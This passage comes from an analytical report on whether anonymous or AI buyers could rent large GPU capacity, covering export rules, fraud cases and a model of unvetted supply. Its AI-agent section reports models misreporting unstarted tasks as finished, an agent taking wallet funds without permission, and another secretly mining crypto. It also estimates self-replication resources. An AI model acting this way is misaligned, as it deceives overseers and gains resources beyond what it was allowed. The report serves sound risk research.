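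The rule might not cover rentals by an anonymous individual, however large. It refers to entities with a headquarters, and neither a private person nor an AI system acting on its own account has one. But a seller asked for 800 H100s by someone who won't give a company name would have good reason to suspect a hidden Chinese buyer, and most would refuse. So the rule may discourage very large anonymous rentals outside the US as a side effect.

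The rule doesn't seem to cover data centers inside the US. Its license requirement applies to exports, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, none of which happens when an American company buys a chip and installs it in Ohio. The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary also refers to "overseas data centers". According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centers in third countries.

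The export rule could even make more hardware available to others in the short run. It probably left 300 megawatts of capacity without its foreign tenants. Any provider with unrented machines has an incentive to rent them out quickly, and the rule doesn't require it to verify a small customer from a country that isn't on the list.

### Bills before Congress

The *Remote Access Security Act* would give the Commerce Department clearer authority over the cloud, including data centers inside the US. It would let the department regulate a foreign person's remote use of a controlled chip over a network if the Secretary of Commerce considers that use a possible serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

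The bill's definition of remote access includes access on a "negligent basis", which is a lower bar than knowledge, though the bill leaves the standard for criminal liability unchanged. A seller that asked its customers nothing might count as negligent under rules based on this definition. But the bill lets Commerce write rules and does not itself require sellers to identify their customers, so whether sellers checked anyone would depend on those rules.

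The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. wtfvote.us' *Remote Access Security Act* lists a companion bill that Senator David McCormick introduced in December 2025, which went to the same committee. Neither bill appears to have moved since. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) still listed the act as upcoming legislation on December 4. If the bills don't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, they will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce them. The November rule covers the overseas data centers that worried many supporters, which may also have made the bill seem less urgent.

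Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, in June 2026. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, the news agency IANS reported in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole (2026)*. These reports could help investigators connect suspicious accounts at different providers, which no single provider can do. But a provider must first notice something suspicious, and it has little to report about a customer if it knows only their email address.

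### The European Union and China

The European Union has no general rule requiring cloud companies to verify who rents their GPUs. Its AI Act puts duties on companies that develop or use AI systems, and requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they trained them. A company that only rents out hardware isn't one of those providers. The Digital Services Act requires larger online marketplaces to identify the traders who sell to consumers through them. On a GPU marketplace, those traders would be the owners of the machines, not the customers.

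Since August 18, 2026, a newer EU law has let a prosecutor or court investigating a crime in one member state order a service provider in another, including a cloud company, to hand over a customer's name, address, payment details and other data. The provider normally has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. But it only has to hand over data it has, and the law doesn't require it to collect names. European rules against money laundering also require cryptocurrency exchanges to identify their customers. An exchange may therefore have a record of someone who buys coins there and spends them on GPUs, even if the GPU seller knows nothing about them.

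China imposes a general duty on cloud sellers to identify their customers, which the US and the EU do not. Its law against telecom and online fraud, in force since December 2022, requires internet companies to obtain a customer's real identity before providing certain services, including cloud services, server hosting and rented server space. If customers won't identify themselves, the company must refuse the sale. The law sets no minimum amount of computing power, so the duty applies even to a single GPU. The large Chinese cloud companies comply through "real-name" registration, which relies on national identity cards for individuals and business licenses for companies.

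China has imposed identity checks on a large cloud industry without stopping its growth, which weakens the objection about cost. Its example is less reassuring about privacy, since the same system helps the state monitor what its citizens do online. It also doesn't show how well the checks work against determined buyers, because real-name systems create demand for borrowed and stolen identities. Anyone with an internet connection can turn to sellers the duty doesn't bind, such as a marketplace in California or a peer-to-peer network not legally based in any country.

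## What disguised and fraudulent buyers have obtained

Court records and press investigations describe buyers who got large amounts of computing power while hiding who they were or who would use it. Individual fraudsters have run up millions of dollars in unpaid cloud bills, enough to rent a few hundred H100s for months. Chinese AI developers have rented thousands of GPUs at a time, and in some cases probably tens of thousands, through other companies. Thieves have used other people's accounts and keys, which sometimes gave them control of machines but in other cases only access to a model.

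### Unpaid cloud bills

Charles O. Parks III, a Nebraska man, took more than $3.5 million worth of computing from two well-known cloud providers between about January and August 2021. He registered accounts under various names and under two companies he ran, MultiMillionaire LLC and CP3O LLC, according to the U.S. Department of Justice press release *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme* (August 2025). The providers gave him higher levels of service. They also let him defer payment, according to the department's *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024). He used the machines to mine the cryptocurrencies Ether, Litecoin and Monero.

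The mined coins were worth nearly $1 million, or less than 29 cents for every dollar of computing, so a buyer who paid the bills would have lost money.

Neither press release gives the reason the scheme stopped in August 2021, though the providers had been asking Parks about his data use and growing unpaid balances. The authorities arrested him on April 13, 2024, more than two and a half years later. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud, and a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison. He had used the names of companies he really owned, which may have helped investigators afterwards but didn't protect the providers.

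An earlier scheme was larger and shorter. Prosecutors allege that Ho Jun Jia, a Singapore citizen, used more than $5 million of unpaid cloud computing to mine cryptocurrency between October 2017 and February 2018, according to The Block's *DOJ charges cryptocurrency miner for stealing $5M worth of computing power* (2019). Ho allegedly used the identities of real people, including a California game developer, a Texas resident and the founder of an Indian technology company. The game developer's finance staff paid some of the bills before anyone discovered the fraud. Ho had accounts at AWS and Google Cloud, SecurityWeek reported, and Singapore police arrested him on September 26, 2019.

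The U.S. Department of Justice also says that Ho was briefly one of AWS's largest consumers of data usage by volume. This must refer to some narrow measure, because $5 million over five months is $1 million a month, and AWS's revenue at the time was more than $1.7 billion a month.

### Stolen accounts and keys

A thief who takes over a cloud account doesn't have to prove his identity, because the real owner has already done so. SecurityWeek's *Hacker Behind $2 Million Cryptocurrency Mining Scheme Arrested in Ukraine* describes the January 2024 arrest of a 29-year-old man suspected of mining about $2 million in cryptocurrency on other people's accounts at one cloud provider. The provider had reported the compromised accounts to Europol, the EU's police agency, a year earlier. The computing was probably worth much more than the $2 million the mining earned. At Parks's rate of return, it would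 have been worth about $7 million, but mining profits vary so much that this estimate is little better than a guess.

Stealing an API key gives a thief much less. An API key is a password that lets software send requests to a company's models. In March 2026, attackers stole one from METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, after a researcher accidentally left the machine that held it open to the internet. Over three weeks, the attackers used about $600,000 worth of credits on publicly available models, according to METR (2026). METR lost no money because the models' developer had given it the credits for free.

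The attackers got model output but no control of any GPUs. A key lets its user send text to the developer's models and receive text back. The user can't load a different model, copy the model's weights or run other programs on the developer's hardware, and the developer can cancel the key at any time. An AI that had escaped with its own weights couldn't use such a key to run them. The key would help it run more copies of itself only if it were one of the models the developer offers.

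METR's explanation of why nobody noticed the theft for so long applies to any large customer. Its evaluations regularly use huge amounts of model output and produce strange error messages, so neither looked suspicious. Its internal dashboard didn't show everyone the requests that the developer had rejected for exceeding the limits. METR also received no bill that might have alerted it, and it couldn't set a spending limit on that key. The theft ended when METR's staff realized that the jump in usage wasn't part of an evaluation and replaced the key.

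A small customer should notice unauthorized charges sooner. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) describes a Mexican software company that normally spent about $180 a month on AI. In February 2026, someone used its API key to run up an $82,314 bill with Google in about two days, or roughly $41,000 a day, compared with $29,000 a day in METR's case.

This kind of access is evidently in demand. In May 2026, a second group targeted METR. The group seemed to want money and may have been looking for a way to access frontier models. METR found no sign that the group obtained any private data.

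### The losses in H100-hours

The table converts these losses into H100-hours at $3.53 each, the median advertised rate in October 2026. The last column shows how many H100s the same money would rent continuously for the length of the scheme.

| Case | Value of the computing | Duration | H100-hours at $3.53 | H100s running nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parks | $3.5 million | about 8 months | 990,000 | 170 |
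| Ho (alleged) | $5 million | about 5 months | 1,420,000 | 390 |
| METR's key | $600,000 | 3 weeks | 170,000 | 340 |
| Mexican company's key | $82,314 | about 2 days | 23,000 | 490 |

These numbers show what the money would rent now, not what the fraudsters had, since the H100 didn't exist in 2017 or 2021. A cloud bill also covers ordinary processors, storage and data transfer. Parks obtained storage as well as processing power, and one of the coins he mined, Monero, is designed for ordinary processors, so a good part of his $3.5 million may have had nothing to do with GPUs.

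The conversion is even less exact for the two keys, because the price of model output includes the developer's other costs and its profit, and the thieves had no GPUs.

The averages also understate peak use. Parks may have begun with a few machines and ended with far more than 170 H100s' worth. Every figure in the last two columns would be 77% higher at the $1.99 that Runpod charged for its cheapest H100s in September. Even then, only the Mexican company's key would exceed 758 H100s, the threshold in the US rule of November 2026, and only for two days.

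### Chinese developers and their go-betweens

The largest amounts of GPU capacity went to Chinese AI developers. Until November 2026, they could usually rent chips abroad that they couldn't legally buy. Many didn't hide their identity from the company that rented them the machines. But there were often several companies between the user and Nvidia, so the firms further up the supply chain could easily be unaware of who the user was.

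Some of these purchases were small. VOA's *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI* describes a 2024 Reuters review of more than 50 tender documents, which found at least 11 Chinese organizations seeking restricted American technology or cloud services. Shenzhen University spent $27,996 on an AWS account with access to A100s and H100s. At $3.53 per GPU-hour, that would pay for one node of eight H100s for about 41 days. The university bought the account through a Chinese intermediary, Yunda Technology. If Amazon had checked its customer's identity, it might have found a genuine company and learned nothing about the university.

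The largest order in those documents was 500 servers with eight A100s each, or 4,000 GPUs, for an institute of the University of Science and Technology of China. A supplier in Hefei filled it. Reuters couldn't find out whose cloud the supplier used, so the machines may have been in China.

Brokers have also built clusters for Chinese customers. Quartz's *Nvidia chips are banned in China*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, describes a former Bitcoin miner named Derek Aw who persuaded investors in the US and Dubai to help buy H100 servers. Aw's company put more than 300 of the servers in an Australian data center, where they ran AI models for a company in Beijing. At the usual eight GPUs per server, that would be about 2,400 H100s. Quartz adds that some Chinese engineers got access to Nvidia chips anonymously, using cryptocurrency. Of the buyers in these reports, these engineers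 are the closest to fully anonymous, but Quartz doesn't say how much capacity they obtained.

*Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025) describes a cluster of similar size in Malaysia. A Chinese AI developer rented about 300 servers there, first through a subsidiary in Singapore and then through a new company in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent. The data center had asked for the change of company, so it almost certainly knew who its customer was.

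In March 2025, four of the developer's engineers flew in from Beijing with 80 terabytes of training data on hard drives, because sending that much over the internet could have taken months. They had spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and the training program. They flew home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters. The work was already finished by June, when Malaysia's government said it was checking the story, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

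INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, got access to about 2,300 Blackwell GPUs in Jakarta, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat bought the GPUs, in 32 racks of 72 each, for about $100 million. The GPUs stayed in Indonesia and INF Tech got only the use of them, although PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* reports that they "made their way to China". Lawyers called the arrangement legal.

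Larger developers have rented more. w.media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* (2026) reported that Datasection, a Japanese company that used to sell data analysis, was operating 20,180 GPUs by May 2026. Nearly all its income from these GPUs came through one intermediary in Tokyo, NauNau Japan, and Datasection won't name the final customer. The Financial Times identified that customer as the Chinese technology group Tencent. According to its report, quoted by Wccftech, the contracts were worth over $1.2 billion and covered a significant part of 15,000 Blackwell GPUs.

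Datasection's accounts are consistent with that report. From October 2025, its GPU business earned about 4.5 billion yen (roughly $29 million) a month. For 15,000 GPUs running all month, that is $2.65 per GPU-hour, a plausible price for a long contract.

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, planned to use about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud. The hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion, according to Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026). Aolani had been renting H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025, and the two companies were considering another 7,000 B200s in Indonesia, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. The rental was indirect but barely disguised, and Nvidia had no objection.

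### Megaspeed and Alibaba

Megaspeed, a neocloud in Singapore, may have supplied even more. Reuters reviewed 110 of its internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion in total, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, is the customer in some of the largest contracts. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists two refundable deposits from Apex, $2.12 billion for 615 systems and $1.52 billion for 440.

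The records list systems instead of GPUs, but their prices and speeds allow an estimate of the number of GPUs. Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, ordered 249 GB300 systems for $804 million, or $3.2 million each. Indosat paid about $3.1 million for each of its 72-GPU racks, so these systems are probably racks too. Another entry adds 44,820 petaflops (quadrillions of operations per second) to the computing power for Apex, at a price of $1.1 billion. A GB300 rack is rated at about 180 petaflops on 16-bit numbers, and 249 × 180 = 44,820. Apex's agreement was therefore very probably for those 249 racks, which contain 17,928 GPUs.

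A second pair of entries matches in the same way. Apex signed a $445 million agreement for 2,248 "modules", and Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 H200 servers. At eight GPUs per server, that is 17,984 H200s. The two agreements would total about 36,000 GPUs.

The deposits suggest a larger number of GPUs, because they amount to nearly $3.5 million per system, roughly the price of a rack. If the 615 systems are racks, they contain about 44,000 GPUs, and the 440 contain about 32,000. But the entries may overlap with each other and with the two agreements above, so adding them all up could count some GPUs twice. Reuters couldn't establish which deals went ahead or who used the machines, and the documents don't show any hardware reaching China. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, and Alibaba says Apex never diverted chips.

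The US government was slow to act. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The government did not blacklist Megaspeed and Apex until November 23, 2026. Malaysia then advised its data centers not to serve seven blacklisted companies, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). DayOne, one of Speedmatrix's landlords, was ending contracts for 18 megawatts, according to *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026). That could power about 8,600 GB300s at SemiAnalysis' rate of 480 per megawatt.

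### Which buyers become known cases

A documented case proves that a buyer once obtained a certain amount of GPU capacity, but it doesn't show how many others tried and failed. To estimate the chance of success, researchers would need providers' records of the accounts they refused or closed, which providers don't publish.

The known cases also leave out buyers who succeeded without being noticed. Parks and Ho became known because they left bills unpaid, and the key thefts came to light because the owners found usage that wasn't theirs. Someone who gives a false name, pays on time and does no visible harm leaves no victim to complain. An AI system with its own money, or a careful criminal, could look just like such a buyer.

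Estimates of chip smuggling to China, which violates export controls, are the closest thing to a measure of how much disguised buying goes undetected. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence of nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025, but its median estimate of the true total is 660,000. Its 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so the documented share could be anywhere from less than a fifth to nearly all. The share is probably lower for small rentals, because a rented node crosses no border where customs could find it.

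Prosecutors and journalists also have little reason to spend months on someone who used a stolen card to rent one node for a weekend, so the known frauds are probably much larger than the typical one. They are also only a small fraction of the total.

Most of the cases also date from when GPUs were easier to rent than in 2026. When Ho and Parks were active, few AI companies were competing for GPUs, and AWS's default GPU quotas, now zero, were at some point far higher. The same fraud would probably obtain less capacity now, at least at the largest clouds. The METR theft is more recent, but a stolen key is useful only if the developer has spare capacity, so the theft is weak evidence of how easily a stranger can rent machines.

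The biggest rentals are the least relevant to an anonymous individual. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have thousands of staff and could commit hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Even the unnamed developer in Malaysia had engineers to fly in and months to plan. An AI system acting alone has none of these resources, and a criminal group would struggle to match them.

Megaspeed is a partial exception, because it shows how quickly a new company can gain trust. Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days of its creation in 2023, and it became the chipmaker's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed* (2026) reported that when reporters visited the registered address of a company listed as Megaspeed (Thailand) in November 2026, they found a two-desk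 office in a coworking space. Megaspeed got its thousands of servers only after Nvidia's approval, however, and someone had to pay for them.

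## How AI agents perform when tested on acquiring compute

As far as anyone knows, the disguised buyers in the recorded cases were all people or companies. An AI system renting for itself has no legal identity, no bank account and no face to show in a camera check, and it can't sign an enforceable contract on its own behalf. According to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper on agents that would earn the money to keep themselves running, such an agent would struggle to use a bank and would depend on sellers that accept cryptocurrency or other digital payments.

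An agent would also have the advantage that it can look for available machines at any hour, which helps because capacity appears and disappears within the day. It can also answer a seller's email at once and fill out forms without getting bored.

But losing an account is worse for an AI running on a single machine than for a human, who can try again the next day, because the AI can't act once that machine shuts down. Strangers can also take an agent's money by sending it written instructions, which it may follow. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, released a tool in February 2026 that gives any agent a wallet. In *Coinbase must be concerned I'm at risk of running out of material*, White responded with a mock instruction telling the AI to transfer all its assets to White. If an agent obeyed a message like that, no bank could reverse the payment.

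### RepliBench

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, from April 2025, is still one of the most detailed public tests of whether an AI could get money and computers for itself. Its scores are out of date because AI developers have since released much stronger models. The institute was worried about an AI copying itself across the internet, so it worked out what would have to happen first. It grouped the resulting 20 families of tasks under the four abilities that self-replication requires.

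The tasks on acquiring money and computing power included signing up for an Amazon cloud account, renting a machine of a suitable size, making a Bitcoin payment, persuading people to hand over money, and passing a simple identity check with a made-up identity. The institute ran them in a closed environment and simulated cloud providers and payment companies where it could.

RepliBench tested seven frontier models. The best one scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on nine when only the hardest versions counted. TakeOverBench, a site that tracks dangerous capabilities, lists Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the top scorer on its *RepliBench* page, at 68%.

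The institute counted a success if at least one of ten attempts worked, so these percentages can be much higher than the success rate of a single attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. A score of 50% then requires a p of only about 6.7%. Ten attempts may be a fair allowance for a sign-up form, where a failure does little harm, but they are too many when a failure means sending a payment to the wrong address or being blocked by the seller after an identity check.

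Getting computing power was among the models' strengths. They could navigate providers' websites, choose machines of the right size and handle cryptocurrency. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. They failed the identity check completely, and the institute concluded that models without human help would face significant barriers in the ordinary financial system. It expected this result to become outdated because image generation had improved since the tests.

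Some of the failures had little to do with ability. Models reported finishing tasks they hadn't started, refused to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated, or skipped steps that seemed ethically dubious. The scores may therefore understate what a model that didn't refuse or skip steps could have done. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can cheaply remove trained-in refusals, as the institute pointed out later that year.

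### Later tests

In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave newer results for 11 of the 20 families. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were still best at obtaining money and computing power, and still struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep access to them. The report gives no separate score for the identity check, so it doesn't show whether models made the expected improvement on it.

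Renting was already easier in 2025 than the steps that followed, at least in simulation, and those later steps have since become easier. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole copying process in simplified tests at Anthropic. The tests were simplified partly by removing some security steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). The study was about spreading to other people's devices rather than renting, so it is evidence that a model could use a machine once it had one, but not evidence about whether it could pay for one.

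Few of the other tests help answer that question. *SOCK* (2025), another benchmark for self-replication, consists of five tasks built around command-line tools and computer processes in a controlled environment. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test of whether agents managing a simulated online service would copy themselves when an automated process kept shutting parts of it down. The machines were already available, so the agents did not have to persuade anyone to rent them out.

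### Agents that pay for their own servers

Outside the laboratory, several companies have built agents that pay for their own hosting. An agent consists of a model and a fairly small program that sends the model text and carries out its answers. The program can run on an ordinary server for a few dollars a month, while a capable model needs one or more GPUs. These agents typically rent only the server and buy the model's output from a company that can cut them off.

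Alby, which makes a Bitcoin wallet, ran and publicized an experiment of this kind in 2026. An agent paid for its infrastructure in bitcoin and set up a second, "child" agent. The hardware was apparently a virtual server, a slice of an ordinary machine. Alby had an obvious interest in the result, and someone presumably supplied the agent's first bitcoin.

Conway Research sells a service that lets its AI agents rent virtual machines without a human first opening an account. The agents pay in stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to the dollar, and use models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others through the service. Each agent has a human "creator" with full rights to audit it. According to the cryptocurrency publication Bankless, the agents are designed to stop running if they don't earn enough to keep themselves going.

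TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview with the founder, reports that thousands of these agents were running in February 2026 and using up $1,000 server credits within minutes. Wen was promoting the product, and the claim is about the agents' spending, not their income. At $3.53 an hour, $1,000 would rent one H100 for about 12 days.

Autonomys' *An AI Agent That Manages Its Own Compute and Remembers Itself* reports that the team behind the Secret Network blockchain has built a similar demonstration, in which an agent manages its own computing power. Autonomys supplied the storage for the demonstration, so this account also comes from a seller.

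Figures for what agents earn are scarcer. *Self-Sovereign Agent* cites an agent that wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. That is $1.19 an hour, enough to rent about a third of an H100. The money came through a publishing platform, which probably paid it into a human's account. A stronger model could no doubt earn more, but an agent that has to run its own model on rented GPUs would need much more income than this.

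The largest rental among these cases was an accident. In May 2026, an agent with access to its operator's Amazon account was supposed to scan DN42, a hobbyist network. A server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job, but the agent rented five large servers and ran up a bill of $6,531 in 24 hours (Cross, 2026, *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*). Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894.

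The five machines had a total of 240 virtual processors and no GPUs. New Amazon accounts start with a quota of five virtual processors, so the operator's account almost certainly had a much higher limit already. Five such machines cost roughly $260 a day at Amazon's usual prices, so most of the bill probably came from other charges, such as network traffic. The agent did not go through any checks itself. It used an account whose operator had already passed them, much as a thief uses a stolen account.

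In all of these cases, a person or company supplied the agent's account, its first money or both. The cases show that software can complete a purchase, but they are much weaker evidence that an AI could become a customer without human help.

Some agents have tried to get money or computing power that nobody gave them. On June 26, 2026, an OpenAI research model couldn't get free tokens to test a trading app, so it spent tokens from a wallet it had no permission to use, according to Grigera Naón's *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (2026). The tokens belonged to a test network and had little real value. A research team affiliated with Alibaba caught an agent trying to mine cryptocurrency during its training, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

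Neither agent rented anything, and mining probably wouldn't have paid for a rental, judging by how little the fraudster Charles Parks earned from it.

Regulation has not caught up with software that makes payments with no human involved. Wu (2026) writes in *Where AI meets blockchain* that the drafters of cryptocurrency rules didn't foresee such payments.

### From a simulated purchase to a fleet

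Renting GPUs from a simulated cloud provider is easier than renting them from a real one. An agent that completed a real Amazon sign-up would have a GPU quota of zero and would then have to convince Amazon to raise it. A simulated provider is also unlikely to run out of machines, as half the real providers SemiAnalysis asked did in early 2026. The UK AI Security Institute never claimed that the simulation was as hard as the real task, and it mainly uses the tests to infer that a model that fails the individual steps probably can't complete the whole process.

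Testers also help the model, often without meaning to. They give it a goal and tools, and because RepliBench measures each ability separately, a model that fails at one stage still gets a fresh start at the next. An agent with a 60% chance of success at each of the four abilities, and only one try at each, would get through all four about 13% of the time (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13). Its odds would improve quickly with several tries, so a real agent's chances depend heavily on which mistakes it can recover from.

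Keeping hundreds of machines is a different problem, and nearly all the evidence on it comes from simulation. In *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026) wrote software for servers that share free media, pay their own rent in Bitcoin and rent more servers when they have money to spare. They ran it on a private copy of the Bitcoin network and an imitation server marketplace. Each server cost €98 a month.

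A starting budget of €10,000 paid for 33 servers within 25 simulated days. No more were added because by then the money was committed to rent, and the last server expired on day 153. At €3.27 per server per day, €10,000 buys about 3,060 server-days, however many servers run at once. The same sum would rent a node of eight H100s for a little over two weeks.

In a second run, the servers received an artificial income, and the fleet stayed between about 40 and 80 servers for most of 510 days. Dogariu and Pouwelse set the income at ten times the rent because their test network lost about half of the payments. The servers still received up to five times what they needed while the income was switched on. They did not solve the problem of finding customers who would pay enough to cover even the rent.

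The software contained no language model. It followed fixed rules, checking its balance every 12 hours and deciding whether to renew, expand or wind down. Renting and renewing servers evidently takes very little intelligence when the seller accepts payment from a program and asks for nothing else. Better models will therefore help agents mostly with other steps, such as earning money and getting past sellers that ask questions.

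A large fleet can also fail all at once, and an agent could do much less about that than about ordinary faults. If a fleet of 300 machines loses 5% a month to faults, the agent has to replace 15, or about one every two days, which it could easily do by working around the clock. But all the servers in the simulation came from one marketplace, and Dogariu and Pouwelse acknowledge that an outage there, or a change in how its software takes orders, would have stopped the whole fleet from renting. A real provider that closes an account ends every rental on it. Running 300 GPUs day and night at $3.53 an hour each costs about $25,000 a day, and most sellers would want to know more about a customer spending that much.

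## Estimating how much one unvetted buyer could rent

A buyer stops renting when the money runs out or when no seller will provide another machine. The number of GPUs an unvetted buyer can obtain, N, is therefore the smaller of two amounts:

N = min( B ÷ (p × h), Σ min(Fᵢ, Lᵢ) )

B is the budget in dollars, p is the price per GPU-hour, and h is the number of hours the buyer keeps each GPU. Fᵢ is the number of suitable GPUs that seller i has free, and Lᵢ is the most that seller i will rent to a customer whose identity it hasn't verified. The Σ adds up the smaller of Fᵢ and Lᵢ over all sellers, so a seller adds nothing if either is zero. Examples are a cloud with 5,000 idle H100s but a quota of zero for new accounts, and a marketplace with high limits but no free machines.

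Public prices make the money side easy to calculate, but any total for the supply side has to rest partly on guesses.

### What the money buys

EconoTimes reported a mid-October transaction price of $2.74 per hour for an H100, which comes to $1,973 for a 30-day month (2.74 × 720 hours). The table shows how many H100s a buyer could run nonstop on each of three budgets.

| Budget | One day | One month | Three months |
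|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1,520 | 51 | 17 |
| $1 million | 15,200 | 507 | 169 |
| $10 million | 152,000 | 5,070 | 1,690 |

An unvetted buyer would probably pay more than this. At October's median advertised rate of $3.53, every number in the table falls by 22%, and $1 million rents 393 H100s for a month instead of 507. Prices have also risen since. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H100 at $2.95 on November 28, which lowers the 507 to 471. At the same article's prices for newer chips, $1 million would rent 202 H200s, 146 B200s or 128 B300s for a month.

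The length of the rental affects how many GPUs a buyer can rent far more than any of these price differences. A million dollars would rent 15,200 H100s for a day, which is more than any unvetted buyer could find, or 169 for three months, which is more realistic.

### What sellers would supply

Estimating supply requires the number of sellers that would rent to the buyer and the average number of GPUs each would provide.

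The best starting point for the number of sellers is the 34 providers that advertised on-demand H100s in October 2026, though not all of them would accept a given newcomer. When SemiAnalysis' reviewers tested marketplaces in 2025, they got a machine running on GPU.net, Hyperbolic and Vast.ai. They ran into obstacles at Aethir and Clore, and Akash's providers didn't bid. At a success rate of about half, a newcomer could rent from 17 of the 34 providers.

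There is even less evidence about the number of GPUs per seller. In a 2024 online discussion about rogue AI, one participant said they had rented three nodes of eight H100s (24 GPUs) the week before "without any KYC". This shows that a rental of that size was possible, but the participant didn't say whether the GPUs came from one seller or how many more were available, and the market has changed since then.

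The next table lists the inputs for December 2026. It covers only H100s and similar data-center chips, and it assumes that the large general clouds provide none, because their GPU quotas for new accounts are generally zero.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers reached in one day | 3 | 9 | 17 | Low: the marketplaces where reviewers got a machine. Middle: guess. High: half of the 34 |
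| Sellers reached in one or three months | 8 | 17 | 34 | Low: guess. Middle: half of the 34. High: all 34 |
| GPUs per seller, one day | 2 | 8 | 24 | Low: about what the reviewers rented. Middle: guess of one node. High: the 2024 purchase |
| GPUs per seller, one month | 8 | 16 | 64 | Guesses of one, two and eight nodes |
| GPUs per seller, three months | 8 | 32 | 128 | Guesses that sellers keep their limits (low) or double them for a customer who pays (middle and high) |

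Multiplying the number of sellers by the number of GPUs per seller gives 6, 72 or 408 H100s within a day. Within a month it gives 64, 272 or 2,176, and within three months 64, 544 or 4,352.

In March 2026, half of the providers SemiAnalysis asked had sold out completely, which halves the number of sellers. The rest presumably had less to spare. If each rented out half as much as in December, which is a guess, the March totals are a quarter of December's, except for the low value for one day, which is zero because SemiAnalysis listed on-demand H100s as sold out that month.

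Listings from early December support the direction of this change but don't show its size. A price-comparison page, *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index (Spot & On-Demand)*, tracked 82 rental listings on December 3, of which 24 were at least 20% below their 90-day median price. Only 32 of the 82 were for H100s, H200s and other GPUs with about 80 gigabytes or more, and none of the listings shows how many machines are available. The December estimates could also be too high, because the success rate of one half comes from tests in 2025, when providers had plenty of spare machines.

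A rough top-down calculation gives some reassurance that the totals aren't absurd. If 1% of the world's roughly 50 million H100-equivalents are offered for short-term rental, and 5% of those are free at any moment, then 25,000 are free worldwide. Both percentages are guesses. The middle estimate for one month would be about 1% of this free stock. The high estimate for three months would be 17%, which is a lot for one unknown customer to rent without sellers noticing.

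Charles Parks's fraud was equivalent to renting about 170 H100s for eight months, which suggests a similar amount of capacity. Demand was lower in 2021, so his case shows that the middle estimates are plausible but doesn't confirm them.

### When money is the limit, and when supply is

Each result below is the smaller of the money and supply figures. Each cell shows the middle estimate, with the range from the low to the high supply values in brackets, and the factor that limits the middle estimate.

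| Budget and period | March 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three budgets, one day | 18 (0–102), supply | 72 (6–408), supply |
| $100,000, one month | 51 (16–51), money | 51, money |
| $100,000, three months | 17 (16–17), money | 17, money |
| $1 million, one month | 68 (16–507), supply | 272 (64–507), supply |
| $1 million, three months | 136 (16–169), supply | 169 (64–169), money |
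| $10 million, one month | 68 (16–544), supply | 272 (64–2,176), supply |
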